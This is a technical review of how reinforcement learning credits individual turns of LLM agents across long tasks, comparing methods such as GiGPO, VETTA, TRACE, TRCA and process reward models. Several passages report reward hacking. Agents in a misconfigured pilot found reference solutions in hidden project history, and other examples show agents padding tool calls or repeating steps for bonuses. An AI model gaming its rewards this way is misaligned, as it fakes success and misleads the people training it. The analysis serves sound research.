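In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped after 130. The script stayed in the agent's home directory, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Across 1,574 runs in which agents wrote code to page through records, scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked they had retrieved everything. The comparison didn't adjust for differences between tasks or models, so the limit may not explain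 the whole gap.

The credit for writing such a script depends on where the episode ends. If the episode ends after the first task, which needs only 100 contacts, the limited script works as well as a careful one, so its credit relative to the careful one is zero. If the episode includes 19 more tasks that use the script, and the limit really reduces success by 9.5 percentage points on each, its credit is about −1.8 successful tasks.

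Froger and colleagues developed a training method, Seq-RL, that lets credit cross task boundaries. Each rollout starts from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens and continues through six tasks. The reward for each task except the last is:

R_i = 0.85 × (score on task i) + 0.15 × (average score on the later tasks)

If the first task succeeds, its reward is 0.91 when two of the next five tasks succeed and 1 when all five do. A reliable script can therefore earn slightly more than a careless one. But within a task, every token the policy writes gets the same reward, so the method doesn't identify which turn helped.

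Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, was trained on phone-assistant tasks in several ways. The training included no software tasks. The table shows the model's success rates in sessions without resets.

| Training | Phone assistant, searching | Phone assistant, taking actions | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 87.9% | 84.4% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks, fresh start | 87.9% | 82.1% | 24.4% |
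| Single tasks after a long history | 92.1% | 85.1% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks after a long history, each rewarded only for its own score | 90.1% | 84.6% | 39.1% |
| Six tasks after a long history, with later scores included (Seq-RL) | 92.5% | 86.3% | 42.0% |

Most of the improvement in software repair came from training on tasks that followed a long history, even when each turn was credited only for its own task. Crediting turns for later tasks' scores as well added between 1.7 and 2.9 points, but the confidence intervals overlap, and Froger and colleagues call the evidence limited. The small weight on later tasks may partly explain the small effect.

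Longer episodes can also lead to rewards for discovering how to cheat. In a pilot run with a misconfigured software environment, agents learned from early tasks to find the reference solutions in hidden project history, and they reached 100% success by the third task. This never happened when each task started fresh. A reward that included later tasks would have given extra credit to the turns that uncovered the solutions.

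Other researchers draw the boundary differently. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, train agents for long sequences of tasks in which the agent keeps updating its notes about the environment. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), one long task consists of several episodes, and the agent clears its conversation between them and continues from saved facts. Every episode gets the same reward, which applies GRPO's uniform credit on a larger scale. For future work, the paper proposes giving an episode more credit if later episodes rely heavily on the facts it saved. However, heavy use wouldn't prove that a fact was helpful. When the experimenters corrupted a saved fact after the conversation had been cleared, the agent never caught the error.

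## Estimating each turn's credit from outcomes

Measuring credit directly, by restoring the state before every turn and trying another action, would multiply the time and compute needed for training. Zhang notes that resetting a sandboxed environment alone can take from seconds to minutes. Researchers have therefore developed less demanding estimates, which mostly reuse the attempts the policy already makes and their outcomes.

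### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

Several attempts at one task sometimes pass through the same point. GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation), which Feng and colleagues published in 2025, takes advantage of this. It calculates the usual GRPO advantage for each attempt, then adds a second comparison:

1. Find all the turns, across the group of attempts, at which the agent saw the same observation.
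2. Calculate the return that followed each of these turns.
3. Subtract the mean return of the matched turns and divide by their standard deviation.
4. Add the result to the attempt's GRPO advantage.

Suppose four attempts at a shopping task reach the same product page. Two choose a size before buying, and both succeed. The other two buy at once, and one succeeds. The mean return is 0.75, so choosing a size gets +0.25 each time before the division. Buying at once gets +0.25 in one attempt and −0.75 in the other, an average of −0.25. With only four attempts, part of this difference may be luck.

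The comparison needs no extra attempts and no second network, so it adds very little computation. But it relies on identical observations meaning identical situations, and two agents may see the same product page even though one already has the wrong item in its basket.

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Feng and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, GiGPO succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, GiGPO succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 56.8% for GRPO.

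Both environments produce many matches. For example, every agent that enters the same simulated kitchen reads much the same description. Matches are rare in open conversation because, although all attempts share the user's opening message, the policy words its first reply differently each time and the user responds to that wording. Suppose each exchange could go only 20 ways, all equally likely. Two conversations would match after three exchanges once in 8,000 times, and a group of eight would contain a match about 0.35% of the time. Real exchanges can go far more than 20 ways. When a turn has no match, the second comparison adds nothing, and GiGPO falls back to GRPO for that turn. Matching only the user's latest message would find more pairs, but "yes, go ahead" means different things after different proposals.

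GiGPO did worse with search agents, which also write their own queries. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters and averaged their scores on four search tests. The smaller model scored 26.5% with GiGPO and 29.5% with GRPO, while the larger scored 29.7% with GiGPO and 32.5% with GRPO.

Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, use a looser match. Two searches count as the same turn if the documents they retrieve overlap substantially. When its context fills up, the policy summarises the history and cites the turns that supplied important evidence. The algorithm then adjusts the advantage of each cited turn:

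- In a successful attempt, a cited turn gets extra credit. The bonus is larger if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a matching turn, and it disappears if a failed attempt cites one.
- In a failed attempt, the penalty can grow if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a matching turn.

These adjustments multiply the attempt's advantage without changing its sign, so a useful search in a failed attempt still gets at least the full penalty.

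On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard search questions over a fixed set of documents, the method beat the best baseline by 8.5 percentage points with Qwen3-8B and by 5.6 points with Qwen3-32B. The test set had 83 questions, so these leads are about seven and five questions.

### Predicting the outcome before each turn

The critic is PPO's second network, which predicts the return. It usually makes a prediction before every token. A turn-level critic makes one before every turn, so it can give credit even when no two attempts match. If V_t is the prediction before turn t, the prediction error is:

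δ_t = r_t + γV_(t+1) − V_t

Generalised advantage estimation, the standard way to turn these errors into advantages, adds the later errors with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + …

With λ at 0, the credit relies only on the critic's next prediction to estimate later rewards, so the critic's errors directly affect the credit. With λ and γ both at 1, the sum equals the total reward received from turn t onwards, minus V_t. This estimate depends less on the critic but is affected by chance in every later turn.

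The effect of λ also depends on whether it is applied per turn or per token. With γ at 1 and λ at 0.95 per turn, a temporal-difference error ten turns later keeps about 60% of its weight. If the same λ were applied at every token and each turn had 200 tokens, an error just one turn later would keep almost none.

ArCHer, from 2024, was an early turn-level method. It trained one network on stored attempts to estimate the Q-value of each complete reply, and used that value as the reward for training the policy that wrote the replies. Zhang reports that ArCHer learned effective multi-turn behaviour in its experiments, while PPO with one reward per attempt did not. Turn-PPO, a simpler method from 2025, runs PPO with each complete reply as one action, both when estimating advantages and when limiting the size of updates. It was more stable than ordinary PPO and ended with better results on WebShop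 and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

SWEET-RL, also from 2025, gives the critic information that the policy doesn't have, such as the correct answer and the rest of the attempt. Suppose a user asks for a program but describes it vaguely. A critic given the reference program can assess whether a clarifying question concerned something important. The policy never receives the reference program during training, so it doesn't need one afterward. SWEET-RL ranks replies by the critic's scores and trains the policy on these comparisons in the style of DPO.

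The method needs a reference answer for every training task. A critic given the reference answer may also reward a lucky guess that matches it. These rewards should average out if the training set contains many tasks in which the same guess would be wrong.

A turn-level advantage still gives every token of a reply the same credit. VETTA, from October 2026, therefore trains one critic to make both kinds of prediction and combines them:

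A(token) = A(turn) + α × [token-level advantage − its average over the reply]

The part in brackets averages zero over each reply, so it can shift credit between tokens but can't change the reply's average credit. In Chen and colleagues' test on WebShop, the success rate was 72.8% with the formula above and 55.0% when they added the token-level advantage without subtracting its average.

They also compared several methods on Sokoban, using a 3-billion-parameter model, and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, using Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows success rates.

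| Method | Sokoban, sparse rewards | Sokoban, dense rewards | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | 63.8% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| PPO with a token-level critic | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

Moving from token-level to turn-level predictions brought most of the improvement, and VETTA's combination added 1.5 to 6.8 points. GiGPO beat GRPO by 35 points with sparse rewards but lost to it by 13 with dense ones. On ALFWorld and WebShop, VETTA led the next-best method by about 6 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the 7B model, it scored 95.5% on ALFWorld and 76.0% on WebShop, and its lead shrank to about 1 point.

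A critic adds computing time, but it can be much smaller than the policy. Chen and colleagues kept only the first two of the critic's 28 layers. On ALFWorld this cut its median time per training step from 152 to 20 seconds, and success rates were higher than with the full critic.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the turn is a suitable unit for a critic's predictions. Ren, Yang and colleagues examined a token-level critic's predictions in 2,048 attempts by a search agent. In the median attempt, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in those predictions. The result comes from one critic in one training run, and it doesn't establish that the predictions were right.

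A critic also needs successes to learn from. If almost every attempt fails, it can be correct nearly every time by always predicting failure. Its prediction errors are then close to zero, and so is the credit for each turn.

### Looking back from the outcome

Hindsight methods start from a known outcome and ask how much more likely it makes each earlier action. The underlying idea dates from 2019 and follows from Bayes' rule:

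P(success | action) / P(success) = P(action | success) / P(action)

All four probabilities are for the same state. In the program-repair example, the agent runs the failing test first in half of its attempts and succeeds in 60% of those, compared with 50% of all attempts. Of its successful attempts, 60% began with the test. Both sides of the equation therefore equal 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. Running the test first gets credit because it is more common in successful attempts than in attempts overall.

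Counting works for an opening move that recurs in many attempts, but later in a long task each state may occur only once. HCAPO (March 2026) uses a language model instead. After an attempt ends, the model reads the complete record, generates alternative continuations for each turn and uses them to revise the turn's estimated value. In effect, it estimates which actions still seem necessary once the outcome is known. The environment doesn't have to run again, so the extra computation comes from running the language model.

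These judgements are still guesses about what a different action would have led to. If the model treats every step before a success as helpful, it gives credit to redundant steps.

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares HCAPO with other methods on ALFWorld, using Qwen2.5-1.5B. HCAPO did best on cleaning tasks, with 97.6% success, compared with 94.8% for GiGPO and 73.9% for GRPO. On tasks where the model picks up an object and places it somewhere, HCAPO reached 88.6%, behind GiGPO's 94.4% but ahead of GRPO's 82.9%.

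### Measuring progress towards a known answer

When a training question has a known answer, each turn can earn credit for making that answer easier to reach. Zhang gives the credit in IGPO (information gain policy optimisation), a 2025 method, as:

credit of turn t = log P(success | history up to t) − log P(success | history up to t−1)

Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the proportional gain, so raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% gives the same reward as raising it from 50% to 100%. A trained verifier or the language model itself estimates this chance, so IGPO depends on a reliable estimate after every turn.

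TRACE, which Tao and colleagues published in July 2026, uses a frozen copy of the starting model. After each tool call, this copy reads the record so far and calculates how probable the correct answer would be as the next text. TRACE turns that probability into credit as follows:

ℓ_k = average log-probability per token of the correct answer after k tool calls

d_k = −ℓ_k + ε

credit of call k+1 = ln(d_k / d_(k+1))

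Here d is the remaining gap, and ε is a small constant set to 0.1 in training. Halving the gap always earns ln 2, about 0.69, whether it falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.4 to 0.2. The credits add up to ln(d_0 / d_T), where T is the number of calls, so a search that adds no evidence can't increase the total.

In one example from Tao and colleagues, an agent was asked where a Filipino Olympian beat a Nepali boxer by unanimous decision. The agent searched, opened a match report that named the Jakarta Expo Boxing Hall, looked for a phrase in the report and then answered correctly. The log-probabilities below are invented, but the credits follow the pattern they report.

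| Step | Average log-probability of the answer | Remaining gap | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −6.0 | 6.1 | |
| Searches | −5.0 | 5.1 | +0.18 |
| Opens the match report | −0.1 | 0.2 | +3.24 |
| Looks for a phrase in the report | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The search gets little credit, although it found the link to the report. TRACE therefore replaces each credit with an average of that credit and the next two, weighted 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The search now gets 1.14, opening the report gets 1.80 and the last call still gets 0.

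TRACE then combines these figures with the outcome. Suppose this attempt was one of two successes out of eight, which gives it a GRPO advantage of 1.73. TRACE adds a share of this advantage to the credit of calls near the end, multiplies each call's total by 0.2 and adds the full GRPO advantage. The search ends up with a credit of 2.31, opening the report gets 2.54 and the redundant last call gets 2.29. Most of each call's credit still comes from the outcome, and opening the report, which was the decisive call, gets only 11% more than the redundant one.

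The turn credit has a larger effect when all eight attempts fail. GRPO then gives no signal, but a search with a credit of 1.14 still gets an advantage of 0.23.

On BrowseComp-Plus, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2% before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 35.6% after TRACE. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6%. GSPO, another outcome-only method, brought the larger model to 39.7%, 2.9 points below TRACE. Across all four search tests, TRACE averaged 34.0% with the smaller model and 38.1% with the larger one, 4.5 and 5.6 points above GRPO.

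The details of the formula also affected the score. The smaller model scored 32.4% when credit was the plain change in log-probability, and 35.5% when it was the logarithm of the gap. Spreading credit over too many later calls lowered the score to 28.9%, below GRPO's. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

This kind of credit can penalize a harmless action for a later mistake, as one failed attempt shows. The agent had to count how many of three women shared a surname, and its record already supported the correct answer, two. It then searched an incomplete page for "Bush", found no match and answered zero. TRACE gave the search a large penalty, although the agent's mistake was to treat the empty result as proof.

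The method also requires a short, known answer. A software repair may be hundreds of lines long, and many different repairs would work, so the probability of one particular version is a poor measure of progress. Advice to a user may have no single correct answer. For code, Tao and colleagues suggest measuring progress by running it.

### Rewarding visible progress

Designers can also decide in advance what a good turn looks like, as Wei, Zeng and colleagues did in a 2025 paper on turn-level reward design. Programs score turns with checkable results, such as a database query or a calculation, and a judge scores turns such as planning or writing to the user. According to Zhang, the mixture did significantly better than either method alone.

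These scores are process rewards added to the outcome reward, so they can change what the policy is trained to do. If every valid query earns 0.1, five valid but unnecessary queries earn 0.5. The designer also has to know which actions are useful, and an unusual but effective approach may earn nothing.

TRCA (transition-wise rubric credit assignment), from August 2026, rewards changes in the environment instead. Zhang and colleagues designed it for the start of training, when successes are rare. In their sample from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 96.5% of attempts failed and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success. Such groups are of little use to methods that compare successes with failures. But human annotators and a language model found useful signals, such as a valid operation or measurable progress, in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts.

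Before training, a language model writes a rubric for each type of task. The rubric lists evidence to find, conditions to achieve and invalid actions to avoid. The algorithm checks each turn against the list by looking at what the environment revealed or how it changed, without calling a judge. It combines two rewards:

turn reward = (1 − w) × reward for everything this turn satisfies + w × reward for what it satisfies for the first time

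The weight w is between 0 and 1, and invalid actions reduce the first reward. Suppose an agent has to heat an egg and put it on a table, and holding the egg is worth 0.25. Picking up the egg for the first time earns the full 0.25. If the agent puts it back and picks it up again, it earns nothing from the second part of the formula, but with w at 0.5 it still earns 0.125 from the first. The formula therefore reduces the incentive to repeat a step but doesn't remove it.

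With Qwen2.5-7B, TRCA improved the WebShop score by 6.0% to 12.6% over the competing methods. With Qwen2.5-3B, it improved the average on seven question-answering tests by 1.9% to 18.3%. The rubric works best where the environment visibly changes. In a conversation, the most important change may be in what the user understands, which no program can detect from a record.

### Why the gains can't be ranked

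It is tempting to line up these gains and pick the largest, but the papers differ in too many ways. Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment report:

| Item | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that credits whole attempts | 40 |
| Same model, data and budget in that comparison | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| Extra cost of the method as a number | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
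| No estimate of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly all the papers compare their method with a baseline, but fewer than half fully match the conditions between the two. If a method makes extra model calls and the baseline doesn't get the same compute, part of the gain may come from the extra compute.

Even the same baseline can have different scores across papers. For GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld's cleaning tasks, the VETTA paper lists 84.5% and the TRCA paper lists 73.9%. This 10.6-point difference is larger than many of the gains reported in the papers. Results on the same benchmark may also come from different test sets. Yin and colleagues split BrowseComp-Plus into 747 training questions and 83 test questions, while Tao and colleagues trained on synthetic questions.

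Error bars often leave out an important source of variation, the random seed used in training. Chen and colleagues report 95.5% on ALFWorld with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, but this comes from testing the same trained model three times, so it doesn't measure how much results could differ between training runs.

Most of the tasks are also short. Zhang gives 5 to 20 turns for ALFWorld and WebShop, and writes that researchers have tested current methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, far fewer than a typical software repair takes. Hard questions don't always produce long attempts either. In one BrowseComp-Plus evaluation by Tao and colleagues, 830 attempts contained 3,742 tool calls, or about 4.5 each. These results are therefore little evidence of how well the methods credit a turn whose effect appears 50 turns later.

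### Whether more attempts would do as well

A developer can skip turn-level credit and use the compute for more attempts instead. GRPO's updates are right on average, so the remaining problem is noise, which four times as many attempts halve. A turn-level estimate may be less noisy, but if it is systematically wrong, more attempts won't correct it. For example, a critic may consistently score clarifying questions too low, or a frozen model may assign an answer a higher probability simply because a page mentions it.

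Some evidence supports this view. On BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO alone produced 22.8 of the 28.4 points that the smaller model gained with TRACE. Microsoft's ThinkingBox training also improved its agent with outcome rewards alone, although the original model already solved most of the tasks occasionally, so it had successes to learn from.

The case is weaker when successes are rare. If every attempt had a 3.5% chance of success, as in TRCA's early sample, only 25% of groups of eight would contain a success. With 64 attempts per group, 90% would, but generating them would take eight times as much compute. In practice, successes cluster on the easier tasks, so on the hardest ones even 64 attempts may all fail. Finer credit also did better in the Sokoban experiment, where Turn-PPO succeeded 78.1% of the time and GRPO with sparse rewards 28.7% after the same number of updates. But that experiment didn't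 test whether GRPO would have caught up if given several times as many attempts.

Zhang found no paper that systematically compares making more attempts with assigning finer credit for the same amount of computing. Zhang expects more attempts to work better for short reasoning tasks and finer credit to be worth the extra computing for long ones. The closest evidence comes from Tao and colleagues, whose larger model did better after 160 updates with TRACE than after 200 with outcome rewards alone. That comparison is based on the number of updates and leaves out the computing needed to score every turn. A fair test would give both methods the same number of GPU-hours, so that GRPO could make more attempts in the time it saves on scoring.

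## Models that score intermediate steps

The methods so far calculate credit from one batch of attempts at a time. A developer can instead train a separate model, called a process reward model, to score individual steps and then apply it to new tasks. The model can provide rewards during training and help a trained agent choose its next action.

### From mathematics to web pages

Process reward models began in mathematics. In 2022, DeepMind researchers led by Jonathan Uesato compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on the final answer alone. In 2023, OpenAI researchers led by Hunter Lightman published PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels for single steps. Mathematics suits this approach because a line such as "so 3x = 12" either follows from the previous line or doesn't. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) describes the usual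 training label as the position of the first wrong step. Later steps get no label because it is unclear what "correct" means after an error.

Steps in web and coding tasks are harder to label. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that clicks a button and lands on the wrong page. The click was a poor choice, but the agent can press the back button and lose only a turn. Another agent has to post a comment and leaves the page to log in, which seems to take it away from its goal but is necessary for posting. Each click makes success more or less likely, depending partly on how well the agent recovers from mistakes, so neither can be labelled simply right or wrong.

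The term "process reward model" therefore covers both models that estimate whether a step is correct and models that estimate a value, which is the chance that the attempt will succeed from that step on. Gadetsky and colleagues use the term in the first sense, while most work on agents uses it in the second.

### Where the labels come from

People can label the steps by hand, but agents take many steps. At one minute per step, labelling 10,000 attempts of 64 turns would take about 10,700 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person. The labellers would also have to guess whether this particular agent would recover from a bad click.

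Repeated continuation estimates the chance of success after a step by experiment instead of by guessing. The developer returns to the state after the step, runs the policy from there to the end of the task several times and counts the successes. If 4 of 16 continuations succeed, the estimated chance of success is 25%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

Some versions keep less of this information. One that Xi and colleagues tested labels a step 1 if any of 16 continuations succeeds, and 0 otherwise. A step with a 20% chance of success would get a 1 about 97% of the time, so the label rarely distinguishes it from a step with a 90% chance.

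The number of turns needed for continuations grows roughly with the square of the attempt's length. In a 64-turn attempt, a continuation from turn 1 may need 63 more turns, one from turn 2 may need 62, and so on. Sixteen continuations from every step would take about 32,000 turns, around 500 times as many as the attempt itself. At 2,000 tokens a turn, labelling one attempt would take roughly 65 million tokens. *AgentRM* (2025) reduces the repetition by organising attempts into a search tree.

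*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) labels actions using complete attempts instead. The policy tries each task several times, and each action's label is the average return of all attempts that took that action in the same state. This method is also called AgentPRM, but it is different from the one by Xi and colleagues. On ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, it raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate from 64.9% to 88.1% over three rounds, each with new attempts and a newly trained step model. Like GiGPO, the method depends on recurring states.

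The cheapest way to label steps is to have a judge read the record and grade each step or pick the better of two attempts. This doesn't require running an environment, but the step model can inherit the judge's biases, such as a preference for needless tool calls. Zhang's caution about unchecked guesses also applies to these labels and to process reward models. A developer could check a few hundred steps against real continuations without labelling the whole dataset that way.

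Expert demonstrations can also replace outcome labels. Choudhury used 10,000 demonstrations to train a step model to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's. After two rounds of reinforcement learning with this model, the agent succeeded on 86.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 63.4% for a model trained only to imitate the demonstrations.

### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues train their step model to predict two quantities, which they call promise and progress:

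promise = Q(s_t, a_t), the chance of eventual success after the action

progress = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_(t−1), a_(t−1))

The last equality holds because an action in their tasks always has the same effect, so the chance of success before a step equals the chance after the previous step. If tools can fail at random, the difference also partly reflects luck.

Let M_t be the model's score for step t and L_t its label. The loss penalises errors in both quantities:

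loss = ½ (M_t − L_t)² + β [(M_t − M_(t−1)) − (L_t − L_(t−1))]²

The weight β is 1 in their experiments. The following example shows what the second term adds:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Promise loss, both steps | Progress loss, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.5 | 0.6 | | |
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Both models are off by 0.1 at each step, but only Model B scores a helpful step as harmful. If promise scores were exact, progress would add no information, because it is the difference between two of them. The extra term helps because learned scores contain errors, and errors that change the order of neighbouring steps are especially damaging.

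The labels come from 16 attempts by the policy at each task, with no need for continuations. The last step's label is the actual outcome. An earlier step's label is the model's score for the step before it plus an advantage from generalised advantage estimation, the weighted sum of prediction errors that critics also use. This spreads information about the outcome back to earlier steps.

Labelling by continuation used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop, the simulated shopping site, and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. It also gave slightly worse results, although the all-or-nothing labels probably put it at a disadvantage. WebShop allows at most 6 turns and BabyAI at most 20. With the same numbers of attempts and continuations, labelling by continuation would use about 32 times as many tokens at 64 turns.

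Xi and colleagues tested the step model mainly in beam search. The agent proposes several actions from each of several saved states, and the step model chooses which resulting states to keep. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B with eight saved states and eight actions from each. The figures are success rates, except for BabyAI, where they are average rewards out of 100.

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft (crafting items) |
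|---|---|---|---|
| No search, policy trained on its own successes | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 |
| Search with an outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a step model that gives every step the final outcome as its label | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Each test has about 100 tasks, so the lead on WebShop is substantial, but the lead on BabyAI is too small to mean much. More search can also lower the success rate. With a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on WebShop, the success rate of search guided by the outcome reward model fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the search grew from two states and two actions to eight of each. Xi and colleagues suggest false positives as one possible cause, since a wider search has more chances to find an attempt that the reward model scores too highly.

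Beam search also requires an environment that can return to saved states. Choudhury's agent avoids this by proposing 16 actions at each turn and carrying out only the one with the highest score. This raised its final success rate from 88.1% to 91.0%.

Evidence that AgentPRM improves training is weaker. Xi and colleagues report that PPO training was steadier with it on two tasks. *ATTNSR* (2026) independently tested an adapted version on ALFWorld, where the trained agent solved 252 of 274 tasks, compared with 250 for PPO with outcome rewards alone. Each method had only one training run, so the two-task difference could easily be chance.

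### Reading step rewards from two models

A step model can also learn without any step labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, call their method OPRL. It compares how likely two language models are to choose the same action. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The policy attempts each task eight times.
2. A program or judge scores the outcomes, and the algorithm pairs good attempts with bad ones.
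3. A second language model, the step model, learns from these pairs to make good attempts more likely than bad ones.
4. The algorithm calculates a reward for every step from the two models' probabilities and updates the policy.

The loss in the third step applies DPO to whole trajectories:

loss = −ln sigmoid(β ln[π_φ(good) / π_old(good)] − β ln[π_φ(bad) / π_old(bad)])

Here π_φ is the step model and π_old is the policy that made the attempts. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with β times the log of the probability ratio as an attempt's score. An attempt's probability ratio is the product of the ratios for its steps, so its logarithm splits into a sum. The reward for one step is its part of that sum:

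step reward = β ln[π_φ(a_t | history) / π_old(a_t | history)]

Liu and colleagues set β to 0.05, so the reward is 0.035 when the step model gives an action twice the policy's probability and −0.035 when it gives the action half the policy's probability.

This form limits the earlier problem that many different turn rewards can fit the same preference between conversations. The probabilities of all actions at a turn must add up to 1, so the step model can raise the reward for some actions only by lowering it for others. This makes the step reward similar to an advantage.

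The algorithm then standardises the step rewards across all eight attempts and adds them to the outcome advantages, so a poor step in a successful attempt can receive a negative signal. When all eight attempts fail, the outcome advantages are zero but the step rewards still differ.

The table shows average success rates over three training runs, with standard deviations. VisualSokoban is a version of Sokoban with images. RLOO uses only outcome rewards and compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others. In these results, OPRL adds its step rewards to RLOO.

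| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4% ± 1.1 | 86.3% ± 0.6 |
| GRPO | 80.1% ± 1.7 | 85.6% ± 2.8 |
| GiGPO | 84.1% ± 3.9 | 85.9% ± 2.6 |
| OPRL | 86.5% ± 2.8 | 91.7% ± 1.2 |

OPRL's lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the variation between runs, but its lead on VisualSokoban is clearer. In a single-run comparison on WebShop, rewarding whole turns also led to more success than rewarding separate tokens (89.1% versus 82.0%).

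OPRL doesn't need states to recur, so Liu and colleagues could also use it on SOTOPIA, a test in which models role-play social situations. GPT-4o scores each model from 0 to 10 on how well it achieves its character's goal. In hard scenarios, when Llama 3.1 8B talked to itself, it scored 7.92 after GRPO and 8.06 after OPRL. When it talked to GPT-4o, the scores were 6.68 and 7.16. Liu and colleagues report these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

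### Rewarding progress without paying for padding

A score for how good a state is should not automatically become the reward for a step that reaches or stays in that state. If a step model scores a state at 0.8 and the developer gives the current score as a reward at every turn, an agent that waits there for ten turns receives 8 points, far more than the 1 point for finishing the task. If the developer rewards only the change in score, the agent receives nothing for waiting.

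Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this idea in 1999. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Then add this reward to each step:

F_t = γΦ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In tasks that end, the potential must be zero once the task is over. They also proved that any added reward without this form can change the optimal policy in some environment.

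The reason is visible when we add up the discounted rewards over T turns:

F_0 + γF_1 + … + γ^(T−1) F_(T−1)

= [γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))]

= γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

= −Φ(s_0)

This sum telescopes, as changes in value do, because the potentials between the start and the end cancel. The final potential is zero, so the total depends only on the starting state and is the same for every policy. An inaccurate potential may slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

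A bonus of 0.1 for each tool call that looks useful has no such guarantee. Suppose an agent can make 5 calls and succeed 80% of the time, or add 15 unnecessary searches and succeed 70% of the time because the results crowd its context. Let the starting potential be 0.3 and γ be 1.

| Reward | 5 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Outcome plus 0.1 per call | 1.3 | 2.7 |
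| Outcome plus change in potential | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The bonus makes padding the better strategy, while the change in potential keeps the original order and gap of 0.1. A learned step model may introduce a similar bonus without anyone specifying it, by giving searches high scores only because successful attempts in its training data contained many of them.

The theorem's guarantee applies to a process reward model's scores only if the developer uses the differences between them as rewards and the training algorithm adds up the later rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is therefore too broad when it calls process reward models a direct application of the theorem.

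Liu and colleagues also describe OPRL's rewards as potential-based. In their derivation, however, an attempt's step rewards add up to a learned score for its outcome plus a constant. Attempts that start from the same state therefore have different totals, so the optimal policy stays the same only if the learned score favours the same policies as the real outcome. The derivation also can't hold exactly when chance affects the outcome, because the probability ratios cover only the agent's actions.

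### Step scores for software repair

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, combine a rubric with tests to train software agents. For each reported bug, a language model lists the files that should matter, the kind of edit to expect and a reasonable number of steps. A judge compares attempts, and a reward model learns from its choices. Although the paper's abstract promises feedback on intermediate steps, reinforcement learning uses one rubric score, s, for each finished attempt:

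reward for a failed attempt = (1 − m)s

reward for a successful attempt = m + (1 − m)s

The score s is between 0 and 1, and m is between 0.5 and 1. If m is 0.8, failures earn at most 0.2 and successes at least 0.8, so a failed attempt can't earn more than a successful one by looking methodical. But when every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's standardisation turns even small differences in s into full-sized advantages.

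Training with the rubric, rather than on test results alone, raised success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked software problems, from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens. The reward model scores single steps only after training, when it helps the agent choose between possible actions. This raised the larger model's success rate to 71.2% and took 37 minutes per problem. Running several complete attempts and choosing one gave 69.9% and took 64 minutes.

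Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, reward the steps themselves during training, but use a program instead of a learned model. Their potential has two parts:

- **Finding the right files** is worth up to 0.05. A file that the reference repair changes counts for 0.2 of its share when its path appears in the agent's search results, and for its full share once the agent has seen its contents.
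- **Passing the tests** is worth up to 0.2. This part grows with the share of originally failing tests that now pass, and shrinks if the agent breaks tests that used to pass.

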